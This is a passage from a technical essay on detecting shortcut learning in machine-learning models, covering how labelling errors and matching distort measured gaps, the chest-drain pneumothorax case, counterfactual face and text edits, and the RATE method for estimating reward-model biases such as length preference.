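Subtracting the second from the first gives

measured gap = (PPV + NPV − 1) × true gap.

With a PPV of 0.8 and an NPV of 0.9, the factor is 0.7. True accuracies of 80% and 70% would appear as 78% and 71%, so a 10-point gap shrinks to 7 points. The factor reaches zero only when the labels carry no information about the shortcut, but a smaller reduction can still bring a gap below the threshold for flagging it. Detecting a 7-point gap also takes about twice as many examples as detecting a 10-point gap.

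Labelling errors shrink the measured gap most when the shortcut is rare. In the validation of BenchMarker, GPT-5's labels for shortcuts agreed with human ones on 82% of a sample chosen to include plenty of items both with and without them. If a labeller is right 82% of the time on each kind of item, and half the items have the shortcut, the factor is 0.64. If only a tenth have it, two thirds of the "with" labels are wrong, the factor falls to 0.31, and a true gap of 10 points is measured as about 3. The labeller's accuracy alone is therefore not enough to correct the gap. The tester needs to check a random sample of each slice to estimate the PPV and NPV, and can then divide the measured gap by the factor.

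The formula assumes that labelling errors are unrelated to the model's performance. Among examples that truly have the shortcut, for instance, the model must do equally well on correctly and incorrectly labelled ones. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from lending where this assumption fails badly. A lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one. The rich neighbourhood is home to 70% of one racial group and 30% of another, equally large group, so the true gap in approvals is 40 points. An auditor who doesn't know the applicants' race guesses it from their neighbourhood. The PPV and NPV of these guesses are both 0.7, so the formula predicts a measured gap of 16 points. The auditor instead finds a gap of 100 points, because the neighbourhood determines both the guess and the loan decision.

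Related errors can also hide more of the gap than the formula predicts. Annotators might notice a hint only when a question is hard enough to make them reread it. Easy questions with hints would then end up in the slice without hints and raise its accuracy. Using one source for both measurements is also risky. According to *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* (2026), the usual shrinkage may not occur when people report both their exposure and their illness in the same questionnaire, because the two sets of errors may be linked. The same problem could arise if one language model both labels the shortcuts and grades the answers.

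### Redundant shortcuts

A model may depend on several shortcuts, each of which is enough to get the right answer. Removing one then changes little, because the model can still use the others.

Li and colleagues built a dataset called UrbanCars to study this. Each image shows a car pasted onto a background with another object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, and the task is to tell urban cars from country ones. In training, the background and the object each agree with the right answer 95% of the time. Both misled the network in only one training image in 400. The test set had equal numbers of every combination, and the drops in accuracy that Li and colleagues report imply these figures for a standard network:

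| | Object agrees | Object misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Background agrees | 99% | 86% |
| Background misleads | 82% | 28% |

A misleading background lowers accuracy by 17 points when the object agrees and by 58 when it doesn't. In a test set with the same mix as the training data, the object would nearly always agree, so the average drop would be about 19 points and the test would not show most of the network's dependence on the background.

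Reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another. Li and colleagues retrained the network with a method that uses labels for the background. The drop in accuracy from a misleading background fell from 14.6 points to 4.2, but the drop from a misleading object rose from 11.3 to 26.9. They compare this to Whac-A-Mole. Their evidence from ImageNet is weaker. Training on images with altered textures raised the accuracy gain from the watermark on carton images from 30 points to 36, but the validation set has only 50 carton images, so the 6-point difference is three images.

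Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, offers a mathematical explanation. In a simple linear model, the intended feature and each shortcut add to the score for the right answer when they point to it and subtract from the score when they don't. The model is right if the total is positive. Take a blurred photograph of a bird, in which the intended feature contributes −1, the background +4 and a watermark +2:

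| | With the watermark | Without the watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Model uses both shortcuts | −1 + 4 + 2 = 5, right | −1 + 4 = 3, right |
| Model retrained to ignore the background | −1 + 2 = 1, right | −1, wrong |

The watermark contributes 2 both before and after retraining. Before retraining, it produces no gap because the background is enough for the right answer. After retraining, whether the model is right depends on the watermark. A larger gap after a repair therefore doesn't prove that the model gives the second shortcut more weight. The repair may only have removed the model's reliance on the first shortcut, which had hidden its dependence on the second.

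Alavi found the same pattern in image networks. In one experiment, both the background and a watermark in bird photographs predicted the species group. Training the network to ignore the background lowered its accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading, but raised its accuracy on the worst combination from 66.5% to 93.4%. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), which tests a method for correcting shortcuts while a network processes an image, suggests that the side effect is often small. In UrbanCars cases with one cue to correct, it reports that the correction noticeably increased the other cue's influence 11.8% of the time, usually by a limited amount.

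In another of Alavi's experiments, a network learned to tell cats from dogs in pictures with eight planted shortcuts. Alavi randomised one shortcut at a time and counted how many predictions changed. In three of five training runs, this test detected no shortcuts, because the seven unchanged ones outweighed the one that was randomised. A second test measured the change in the margin, which is how strongly the network favours one answer over the other, and detected all eight. Even an intervention can therefore miss a redundant shortcut if the tester looks only at the final answer. A slice comparison has the same weakness, and comparing average margins as well as accuracies would make it more sensitive.

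The intended feature can also act as the backup. *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026) studies models that answer questions about images and then reconsider their answers. These models can reuse premises from their earlier text instead of checking the image again. A correct final answer didn't show that a model had stopped reusing them. When the researchers weakened the current evidence, dependence on the earlier text reappeared in all 16 models. A test set of clear images could miss this shortcut, because the image would usually be enough for a correct answer.

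### Matching too closely

Matching can also remove the variation that the tester wants to measure, most clearly when the tester matches on the shortcut itself. Suppose a tester pairs each of a model's errors with a correct answer to find out what the errors have in common, and requires both photographs in a pair to show a person or neither. People will then be equally common among errors and correct answers, whether or not the model uses them as a shortcut. *Selecting Controls for Assessing Interaction in Nested Case-control Studies* makes this point about medical studies, where matching patients and controls on an exposure makes it impossible to estimate the exposure's main effect from the matched data.

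Matching on something the shortcut affects, such as the model's confidence, can hide the whole effect. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time when it is confident and 60% when it isn't, and the shortcut raises the share of confident answers from 40% to 70%. Accuracy rises from 72% to 81%. But if the tester matches on confidence, the 9-point gap disappears, because the whole effect passes through confidence. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) show in *Not always towards the null* that the bias from controlling for such a variable need not be towards zero when the effect takes more than one route. In their simulation, education raised the risk of breast cancer by 2 percentage points overall. Adjusting for smoking, which education reduces, made the increase look like 13 points.

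Matching on a rich description of each example is riskier than it looks. A tester might match texts on embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents them, hoping to capture topic, style and difficulty at once. The embedding will usually record the shortcut as well. Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, prove a limit on how many comparable examples can then remain. Let *R* be the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve when predicting the shortcut from the embedding. For any α between 0 and ½,

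share of texts with a propensity score between α and 1 − α ≤ *R*/α.

If a classifier can identify the shortcut with 1% error, at most 10% of the texts have a propensity score between 0.1 and 0.9. If it makes no errors, every score is 0 or 1 and no text has a counterpart. In the few close pairs that a tester finds, the shortcut is likely to be faint or the label wrong, and a model may barely respond to the shortcut.

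Neubrander and colleagues recommend masking the words that define the property under study before computing the embeddings. "I loved this book" and "I hated this book" then get the same embedding, but a book review still gets a different one from a film review. Erasing everything that predicts the shortcut would also erase confounders, because they predict it too. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, instead train a representation to keep the information needed to adjust for confounders and discard whatever predicts only the property.

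The mask can also reveal the shortcut. Neubrander and colleagues describe a case where only one group of texts contains a word to mask, so the mask identifies the group. Covering people with grey boxes before matching photographs would create the same problem, because only the photographs with people would have boxes.

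## What did the chest-drain case show?

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which makes the lung collapse. Doctors often let the air out with a chest drain, which is usually easy to see on an X-ray. A model trained to detect pneumothorax may therefore learn to detect drains instead. It would then work best for patients who have already been treated. They need it least, because a treated pneumothorax is usually harmless, while an untreated one can be fatal.

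### The first gap

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a copy of CheXNet, a network trained on the NIH collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the model's mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no chest drain, and then labelled the pneumothorax cases in the test set by whether they showed one. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with drains and 0.77 for cases without. Drains appeared in 80% of the positive cases, so the overall figure mostly measured how well the model detected pneumothoraces that doctors had already treated.

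The reported overall AUC of 0.87 is slightly lower than the two slice AUCs would suggest. If both slices used the same negatives, the overall AUC would be the average of the other two weighted by drain share, 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.91. An overall AUC of 0.87 would fit a drain share of about 59%. Perhaps the slices had different negatives, or the drain share was lower in the images used for the AUCs. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) reported a lower share in a sample of 3,543 pneumothorax cases from the same collection, with drains in 49.5% of the men and 42.8% of the women.

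Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also report that 90% of the model's alarms were correct in cases with drains, compared with 60% in cases without. This is weaker evidence than the AUCs because pneumothorax is much more common among patients with drains, so a larger share of alarms would be correct in that group even if the model ignored the drain.

They had expected the gap partly because they thought images with drains had more accurate labels. Software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and some of the "pneumothorax" images without drains may have shown no pneumothorax at all. If a share *e* of them were mislabelled in this way, and the model scored those like any other negative, then

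measured AUC = (1 − *e*) × true AUC + *e* × 0.5.

Label errors alone would lower the AUC from 0.94 to 0.77 only if *e* were about 39%. That rate seems too high for label errors to explain the whole gap, but a smaller one could explain part of it.

### The replication

Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues trained new networks on CheXpert. With 24,000 training images, the AUC was 0.81 on a test set where half the positives had drains, 0.85 when all of them did and 0.77 when none did. They then tested the same networks on NIH images:

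| Test images | Half the positives with drains | All with drains | None with drains | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.810 | 0.847 | 0.767 | 0.080 |
| NIH | 0.744 | 0.811 | 0.655 | 0.156 |

The gap nearly doubled even though the networks were the same, so its size depends on the test images as well as on the model. Drains may have been easier to see in the NIH images, or the cases without drains may have been harder to classify.

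None of the negatives in these test sets had a drain. A network that detected drains perfectly and ignored everything else would therefore have had an AUC of 1 on the positives with drains and 0.5 on those without. The AUC of 0.77 without drains shows that the networks had learned something else that helps to identify pneumothorax. The test also could not reveal false alarms caused by drains. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues say that their results validate earlier findings about networks "memorizing chest drains as shortcuts", but they replicated only the gap in AUC between positives with and without drains.

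### Are treated cases easier to see?

Doctors may leave a small pneumothorax to heal and drain a large one. Cases with drains could then be larger and easier to detect, which would produce a gap even if the model ignored the drain. But a drain also lets the air out, so an X-ray taken after treatment may show only a small pneumothorax. We would need data on both size and drains to find out which effect matters more.

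In *Impact of Confounding Thoracic Tubes and Pleural Dehiscence Extent*, Rueckel, Trappmann and colleagues recorded chest drains and pneumothorax size for 6,434 X-rays of patients lying on their backs, 1,652 of whom had a pneumothorax. They tested two models, including another public version of CheXNet. CheXNet performed better on larger pneumothoraces, with an AUC of 0.722 for those less than 1 cm wide and 0.818 for those over 2 cm.

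Size can explain the drain gap only if the cases with drains were larger. Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues (2022), in *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, give the figures for the 1,476 patients in this group with a pneumothorax on one side:

| Width of the pneumothorax | Share with a drain | AUC for cases without drains, against negatives with drains |
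|---|---|---|
| Under 1 cm | 72.4% | 0.593 |
| 1–2 cm | 76.1% | 0.483 |
| Over 2 cm | 71.6% | 0.550 |

CheXNet could hardly distinguish even a large untreated pneumothorax from an X-ray that showed a drain and no pneumothorax (AUC 0.55). When the large pneumothoraces had drains and the negatives did not, its AUC was 0.875. Size is an unlikely explanation for the difference, because both figures are for pneumothoraces over 2 cm and drains were about equally common at every size. The difference of 0.325 is larger than an ordinary drain gap would be, because the negatives change as well as the positives.

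The NIH images show a similar pattern. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (Li, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025) used a set of 4,758 X-rays from a public competition based on that collection. Drains appeared in 76.8% of the smallest quarter of pneumothoraces and 70.9% of the largest. If size affected the gap in these images, it probably made the gap slightly smaller.

Cases without drains could still be harder to detect for some other reason, but they are readable. Rudolph and colleagues tested CheXNet on 563 emergency X-rays with no drains or other foreign material. Its AUC for pneumothorax was 0.719, while the combined judgment of three trainee radiologists reached 0.964.

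Another way to test for difficulty is to run a different model on the same images. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, compared several models on 3,062 X-rays from the Munich hospital. For one model, experts had outlined the pneumothorax in every positive training image so that the model could learn to locate it. An earlier version had outlines for only 47% of its positive training images.

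| Model | AUC without drains | AUC with drains | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines for 47% of positives | 0.601 | 0.767 | 0.166 |
| Outlines for all positives | 0.831 | 0.892 | 0.061 |

If the cases without drains were simply harder, by the same amount for both models, the gap should have stayed the same. It shrank by about 0.1, which suggests that much of the earlier model's gap came from the model rather than from harder cases. Other differences between the models could also have affected the gap. The better model trained on X-rays from more hospitals, including a few from the hospital that supplied the test images, and its AUC was closer to 1, which leaves less room for a gap. Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020, *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*) report comparable performance with and without drains for a model that first locates the lungs and then examines the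 most suspicious patches.

These studies make size an unlikely explanation and general difficulty a weaker one, but they do not rule out features that accompany drains. Rueckel and colleagues mention other catheters and illnesses as possible hidden confounders. A model that responded to those might produce the same results without responding to the drain.

### The difference between men and women

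Drains may also help explain why pneumothorax models perform differently for men and women, a difference earlier researchers had found even after training on equal numbers of both. Olesen and colleagues found that among CheXpert patients without a pneumothorax, 23.0% of the men had a drain, compared with 14.7% of the women. A model that treats a drain as a sign of pneumothorax would therefore raise more false alarms for men.

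They trained networks on CheXpert and compared the AUCs for men and women. The difference was significant on the natural mix of patients (p < 0.001), but not after they made drains equally common in both sexes (p > 0.1). They write that drain shortcut learning "causes" the performance gap, though in the abstract they write more cautiously that differences in how common the shortcuts are "appear to cause" it.

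The balancing test alone does not justify the stronger wording, because a loss of significance doesn't show that the difference shrank by more than chance. In an invented example, the AUCs differ by 0.030 before balancing, with a standard error of 0.008, and by 0.015 afterwards, with a standard error of 0.010. The p-value rises from below 0.001 to 0.13. Yet if the two estimates are independent, the change of 0.015 has a standard error of about 0.013, so it could easily be chance. Olesen and colleagues needed to estimate the change itself and give an interval for it.

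Even a clear reduction would leave the cause uncertain, because making drains equally common also evens out whatever accompanies them. Olesen and colleagues acknowledge that differences in other illnesses could explain the performance gap. They also found that the networks gave higher scores to images with drains in both sexes, whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax. Differences in how visible a pneumothorax is can't explain higher scores among patients who don't have one, but another feature that tends to appear with drains could. The results support the narrower claim that drains or something associated with them probably account for part of the difference between the sexes.

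In their search for poorly classified slices, they also found that heart-monitor cables were a possible shortcut for models that detect atelectasis, another form of lung collapse. Among patients without atelectasis, cables appeared in 95% of the images they checked from the worst slice and 10% of those from the best. Among patients with it, cables appeared in 50% of the images from the worst slice and 99% of those from the best. The cables were therefore associated with worse performance in patients without atelectasis and better performance in patients with it. Image quality does not easily explain this reversal, since it should affect both groups in the same direction, but something else that the monitored patients share could.

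### Adding and removing drains

Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) write in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* that comparing performance with and without a suspected shortcut may give some indication but "cannot confirm shortcut learning", because the two groups of images may differ in other ways. So they compared each X-ray with a copy edited to change the shortcut.

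The editor uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into realistic images. It adds noise to an X-ray and removes it in steps, while a separate classifier steers the result towards an image with or without a drain. The method computes a mask as it goes to confine the changes to a small region.

They also controlled what the models under test had learned. They built three training sets from NIH images, in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain. In the 50% set, drains carried no information about the disease. They trained a network on each and gave all three the same test set, which had equal numbers of every combination of drain and pneumothorax, along with a copy in which the editor had flipped every drain. The prediction is a probability between 0 and 1:

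| Training positives with a drain | Average change, ignoring direction | Change when adding a drain | Change when removing a drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.13 | +0.22 | −0.04 |
| 75% | 0.07 | +0.10 | −0.01 |
| 50% | 0.03 | +0.02 | +0.01 |

The more closely drains were associated with pneumothorax in training, the more the predictions changed. These changes are much stronger evidence of shortcut dependence than a gap between slices, because each patient is compared with themselves. For the 100% network, the average of 0.22 and 0.04 is 0.13, the same as the average change ignoring direction, so few predictions can have moved far in the wrong direction.

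Flipping the drains left that network's AUC at 0.65. The design should produce this result even when a network uses the shortcut, because flipping every drain in a balanced test set creates another balanced test set, with the same numbers of helpful and misleading drains. The network's dependence on drains is visible in its individual predictions but cancels out in the AUC.

Adding a drain had a much larger effect than removing one. Perhaps the 100% network could still detect other signs of treatment after the drain was gone, or the editor left traces of the drain behind. Removal had the larger effect when Weng and colleagues ran the same test on CheXpert with pacemakers as the suspected shortcut for an enlarged heart. For the network trained with pacemakers in all the positive cases, removing one lowered the prediction by 0.40 and adding one raised it by 0.26.

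The pacemaker results also show why the direction of the change matters. The average size of the change, ignoring direction, was 0.36, 0.15 and 0.12 for the 100%, 75% and 50% networks. The 50% network had no reason to learn the shortcut, and its predictions rose by only 0.01 on average when a pacemaker was removed and by 0.02 when one was added. Most of its 0.12 therefore came from increases and decreases that cancelled out, probably caused by side effects of editing. This makes the 0.15 for the 75% network weak evidence of dependence on its own. The better evidence is that removing a pacemaker lowered that network's predictions by 0.14.

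The drain test also has weaknesses. The NIH collection had no drain labels for patients without a pneumothorax, so Weng and colleagues trained a classifier on 3,543 labelled images and used its most confident predictions as labels for the rest. Edits can also change more than the drain. *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026) warns that an edited X-ray can show the requested change but also alter another finding or move a medical device. *RadEdit* (2023) describes an editor called LANCE that was meant to remove only the pneumothorax but also removed the drain. RadEdit avoids this by using outlines of both the pneumothorax and the drain. Weng and colleagues tried to limit the problem by using the mask, and by training the classifier that steers the editor on only those patients who had the disease.

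The test also does not show how much the 2019 model depended on drains. Weng and colleagues trained new networks, using 2,771 images for the drain experiment, whereas CheXNet learned from a far larger set with its natural mix of patients. The 80% share of drains in the 2019 test set lies between the 75% and 100% shares in their experiment, but the older model's predictions would not necessarily change by between 0.07 and 0.13, because its dependence on drains would also reflect how common they were among the training images without a pneumothorax and how the network was trained. To find out, someone would have to run the original and edited X-rays through that model.

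### Work in 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments suggest that training details matter a great deal. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* also used training sets, this time from CheXpert, in which 75% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain and drains were correspondingly rare among the negatives. A standard network had an AUC of 0.995 on aligned examples, where only patients with a pneumothorax had drains, and 0.23 on conflicting examples, where only patients without a pneumothorax had drains.

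The network ranked a healthy patient with a drain above a sick patient without one in about 77% of pairs. Difficulty alone is a poor explanation for an AUC that far below 0.5. If the cases without drains were merely hard to detect, the AUC would fall towards 0.5 but not below it. The test set had only 100 images, so the exact figure is uncertain.

This looks like a much stronger dependence than Weng and colleagues found at the same 75%, but the measures differ, and a modest change in predicted probability can reverse many rankings if the scores are close together. The networks and training schedules also differed. The CheXpert experiment kept only images that a classifier had confidently sorted as having a drain or not, which probably made the drains easier to learn.

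The researchers then adjusted the scores separately for images with and without drains, as if pneumothorax were equally common in both groups. For example, if 75% of patients with drains have a pneumothorax, a score of 0.75 in that group adds no information beyond the presence of the drain, so the adjustment moves it to 0.5. If 25% of patients without drains have the disease, a score of 0.25 in that group also becomes 0.5. After this correction, the AUC was 0.73 on both aligned and conflicting examples. The network had therefore also learned useful signs of the disease, but the weight it gave to the drain had masked them in the original scores.

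Newer foundation models, which learn general image features from large collections, also had the problem. The researchers trained small classifiers on the features of two such models, leaving the models unchanged. With MedImageInsight, the AUC was 0.90 on aligned examples and 0.64 on conflicting ones. The adjustment overcorrected, changing these to 0.73 and 0.89. Li and colleagues tested eight foundation models on small pneumothoraces with and without drains and concluded that the models use drains as shortcuts. Their comparison held pneumothorax size roughly constant, but it did not add or remove drains within the same image.

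Drain labels remain a weak point. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), which used AI coding agents to develop medical models, had an agent build a detector to label drains for its own shortcut experiment. On a test set with known labels, the detector found every drain and was 97.1% accurate, so all its errors were false alarms. In groups where drains are rare, even a few false alarms can make up much of the slice labeled as having drains. The researchers applied the detector to NIH images and to collections from other hospitals without checking the labels by hand, and they acknowledge that some may be wrong.

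## How often do observed gaps and controlled tests disagree?

Measuring how often they disagree requires testing the same models in two ways, by comparing unaltered examples and by changing the suspected feature directly. Researchers can change the feature by editing an example, generating a new one or, for an AI agent, replaying a recorded run with one element altered. A handful of studies have combined observation with intervention, on faces, written answers, restaurant reviews, court cases and voices. In most of them, both methods show that the feature matters but give different estimates of how much. In the study of faces, the observed gap probably pointed to the wrong feature.

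The idea of checking observed gaps against controlled tests comes from labour economics. In the 1970s, the National Supported Work programme gave temporary jobs to Americans who struggled to find work, and it admitted applicants at random. This let LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, measure the programme's effect directly. It raised men's yearly earnings by about $900. LaLonde then set the randomised control group aside and compared the same trainees with men from national surveys, as an economist without an experiment would have to. The trainees earned about $15,600 less than one of these survey groups, mostly because the men in the survey had been earning more all along. Statistical adjustment brought many of the estimates closer to the experimental result, but they still varied widely, and the standard checks did not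 reliably identify the accurate ones.

### Faces

The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark is a set of portraits of politicians from six national parliaments in Africa and Scandinavia. In 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru used it to test three commercial systems that classify faces as male or female. All three made many more errors on dark-skinned women than on any other group.

Either dark skin or short hair could explain the errors. Almost none of the light-skinned women in the portraits have short hair. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 4% of long-haired women and 20% of short-haired women, whatever their skin colour. If 5% of the light-skinned women and 60% of the dark-skinned women have short hair, it will misclassify 4.8% of the light-skinned women and 13.6% of the dark-skinned women.

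Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) tested this possibility in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*. They trained two gender classifiers on different public collections of faces, and both did worst on dark-skinned women in the portraits, as the commercial systems had. They then tested both classifiers on artificial faces that differed in chosen attributes.

The faces came from StyleGAN2, a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic portrait. Balakrishnan and colleagues generated 5,000 random faces and paid people to rate each one for attributes such as age, skin colour and hair length. They used the ratings to work out how to adjust the numbers to change one attribute. Their first attempts changed other attributes too (for example, shortening the hair made faces look more masculine), so they corrected each change to leave the other rated attributes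 alone. They then made eight faces from each of 1,000 starting points, covering every combination of two skin tones, two hair lengths and two genders.

The generator sometimes failed to produce the intended attributes, so people rated the new faces too, and the researchers used those ratings as the right answers. They collected about 520,000 ratings in about ten hours, at 1.2 cents each, or a little over $6,000 in total. After removing children, teenagers, fake-looking faces and faces with an ambiguous gender, skin tone or hair length, they had 5,335 images.

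| Attribute | Portraits of politicians | Generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | More errors on women | More errors on women |
| Skin colour | Most errors on dark-skinned women | No consistent difference |
| Hair length | Too few short-haired, light-skinned women and long-haired men to tell | More errors on short-haired women, little difference among men |

The two methods lead to different fixes. An engineer who relied on the gap observed in the portraits would add photographs of dark-skinned women to the training data, while one who relied on the generated faces would instead add short-haired women and long-haired men of every skin colour.

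The grids are good evidence that hair length matters for women, because they compare versions of the same face, but they are weaker evidence that skin colour does not matter. When the generator turned a dark-skinned man into a woman, it tended to add earrings, which nobody had rated. Earrings could help a classifier recognise dark-skinned women and so hide a real disadvantage. Long hair on men often came with a beard, which may be why it caused few errors. Dropping the ambiguous faces also removed the cases where a small effect of skin colour would be most likely to change the classifier's answer.

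Balakrishnan and colleagues also report that age and facial hair affect errors, but the grids varied only gender, skin colour and hair length. Those two results come from a regression across all the images, which compares different faces and adjusts for the other ratings. They are therefore observational, even though the faces are artificial, and an unrated property could have produced them.

The study also did not run the commercial systems on the generated faces, so it does not show why those systems failed. The gap in the portraits is still an accurate description of how the classifiers performed. They misclassified dark-skinned women more often, which matters to those women whether the cause is their skin or their hair.

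A later study shows that a racial gap can persist in a controlled test. Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, tested three models that decide whether two photographs show the same person. They generated faces for 600 intended identities, formed 48,000 pairs and asked nine people per pair whether the two faces matched. All three models were less accurate on Black and East Asian faces than on White ones, and removing the hair from the images gave similar results. They measured these differences only on generated faces, so the study doesn't show whether slices of real photographs would give the same result.

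### Reward models

A reward model scores a language model's answers so that training can favour the better ones. Developers worry that reward models favour long answers regardless of their content. The obvious check is to compare the average scores of long and short answers, which Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) call the naive estimator in *RATE*. This is the observed gap, measured in reward instead of accuracy. If long answers also tend to be more careful, the estimate includes the reward for care.

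Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rewrite each answer so that only the attribute being tested, such as length, changed. But GPT-4o made other changes too. It nearly always corrected typos, and a reward model may score the rewritten answer higher for that reason alone.

One example of the problem uses a feature that should make no difference, whether a film review starts with a vowel. One review that started with a vowel was full of typing errors and received a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also corrected the errors, and the reward rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points. But when GPT-4o rewrote the rewrite to start with a vowel again, the reward stayed at −5.6, because both rewrites were free of errors.

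RATE uses this second comparison throughout. For an answer that has the attribute, the first rewrite removes it and the second restores it, so

estimated effect = R(rewritten twice) − R(rewritten once)

where R is the reward. For an answer that lacks the attribute, the version rewritten once is the one that has it, so the subtraction runs the other way. Averaging over all the answers gives an estimate of the average effect.

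The side effects cancel under two assumptions. Suppose that the reward is a sum,

R = A(*w*, *z*) + B(*u*)

where *w* is 1 if the answer has the attribute and 0 if not, *z* stands for everything the rewriter leaves alone, such as the topic, and *u* stands for everything it may disturb, such as spelling. For an answer that started with the attribute,

R(rewritten twice) − R(rewritten once) = A(1, *z*) − A(0, *z*) + B(*u*₂) − B(*u*₁).

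The first two terms are the effect. The last two cancel on average if the rewriter changes *u* in the same way whether it adds or removes the attribute. Writing the reward as a sum means assuming that a typing error lowers the reward by the same amount in a long answer as in a short one.

Both assumptions can fail. If GPT-4o adds headings whenever it lengthens an answer and removes them whenever it shortens one, the estimated effect of length will include the effect of the headings. If length affects the reward model's score only for badly written answers, RATE will not detect this, because both versions it compares are well written. Some rewrite requests don't make sense. When asked to make a neutral question about folding clothes negative, GPT-4o produced one about folding them so that they were "frustratingly square". Reber and colleagues avoided datasets where this happened often.

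The RATE paper tested its method on cases where the answer was known or nearly so. When typing errors were added to more and more of the words in reviews that began with a vowel, the naive estimate and the single-rewrite estimate both moved further below zero, while RATE stayed close to it. Another test replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, because a review's length should hardly affect whether it sounds positive. The test sets were built from about 9,000 film reviews. In one set, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long. In the most extreme set, every positive review was long and every negative one short, so comparing long reviews with short ones was the same as comparing positive ones with negative ones. The naive estimate changed greatly across these sets even though the classifier was the same, while RATE stayed near zero.

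On real reward models, the naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, but smaller ones for sentiment, so the error can go in either direction. Longer answers probably scored well partly because they were better in other ways. Positive answers were probably worse than negative ones in some other way, which hid part of the reward for positive sentiment.

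The difference matters when a developer tries to repair a model. The company NCSOFT built one of the reward models to correct biases in an earlier model, including a preference for length. The improvement looked large in the naive estimates but smaller under RATE, which also indicated that the new model may have started to penalise complexity.

Reber and colleagues may go too far in suggesting that the well-known length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. Nobody knows the true effect of length on these models, so the case for RATE depends on the artificial tests. The two methods may also measure different things. In natural data, a long answer can be several times the length of a short one and usually has more to say. An answer that GPT-4o has lengthened while changing "nothing else" may be only somewhat longer and contain mostly padding. A reward model could give almost no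 extra score for padding and still give higher scores to answers that are long in the way natural ones are. Whether this is a fault depends on whether the extra material is useful.

### Restaurant reviews

Human editors can avoid some of the side effects of automatic rewriting. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid people to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews as if one thing about the meal had been different. An editor might make the food bad, or remove any mention of it, and leave the service, the ambiance and the noise as they were. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five other people labelled each text, and in 99% of cases the majority agreed that the editor had made the intended change.

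Abraham and colleagues then trained models to predict a review's star rating. Food and service are legitimate reasons for a high rating, so this is not a test for shortcuts. It is a test of the methods, because the edits show how much each model really responds to each aspect. For BERT, a widely used language model, the average changes were close to those in human ratings for food and noise, but larger for the other two aspects:

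| Change from negative to positive | Human ratings | BERT's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Food | +1.84 stars | +1.90 stars |
| Service | +0.98 | +1.42 |
| Ambiance | +0.93 | +1.27 |
| Noise | +0.72 | +0.75 |

Restaurants with good service often have good food too, so the model may have learned a mild shortcut, treating one as a sign of the other. This could explain the larger response to service, though the two columns may not average over exactly the same reviews.

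The main experiment tested how well other methods could predict these changes without seeing the edits. One method used the plain gap, which is the average prediction for all reviews that praise the food minus the average for all that criticise it. Another used a form of matching. To estimate how the prediction would change if a review criticised the food, it found a real review that did so and had the same labels for service, ambiance and noise, then compared the model's predictions for the two. A third method fitted a regression to the labels. The rest examined or altered the model's internal representations.

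Matching did best overall at predicting both the direction and the size of the changes, ahead of the plain gap. Only the regression and one internal method equalled the best result on any measure. Abraham and colleagues present this as bad news for methods of explaining models, since a simple baseline beat nearly all of them. The result is encouraging for anyone who compares slices, because the baseline is a matched comparison and the extra labels improved it.

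How often observed gaps and controlled tests disagree probably depends on the subject. Much of what a restaurant review says is about food, service, ambiance and noise, so matching reviews on three of these leaves few differences besides the fourth that affect the rating. No list that short covers as much of what appears in a photograph of a tennis racket.

The scoring also favours matching because Abraham and colleagues compared the predicted and actual changes review by review, while the plain gap predicts the same change for every review. Suppose bad food lowers the prediction by 2 stars in half the reviews and has no effect in the rest. A gap of 1 star would equal the average effect but be wrong by a star for every review. The ranking therefore doesn't show how far the gap was from the average effect, the comparison that matters most for a flag.

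Even human edits are not perfectly controlled. In one published pair, two versions of a restaurant review are supposed to differ only in what they say about the ambiance. But the edit changed the verdict on the whole visit, from the writers hating their afternoon at the restaurant to loving it. The human rating went from one star to five.

### Tribunal claims

Watson and colleagues used Macro-F1 to compare their models' performance on leaky and clean tribunal claims. For each outcome (win, loss or other), F1 combines the share of the model's predictions of that outcome that are right with the share of actual cases it finds. Macro-F1 averages the three F1 scores, so rare outcomes count as much as common ones. A perfect score is 100. Always predicting a loss would score about 22 on data with the study's overall mix of outcomes, and legal experts given the same information as the models scored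 about 51.

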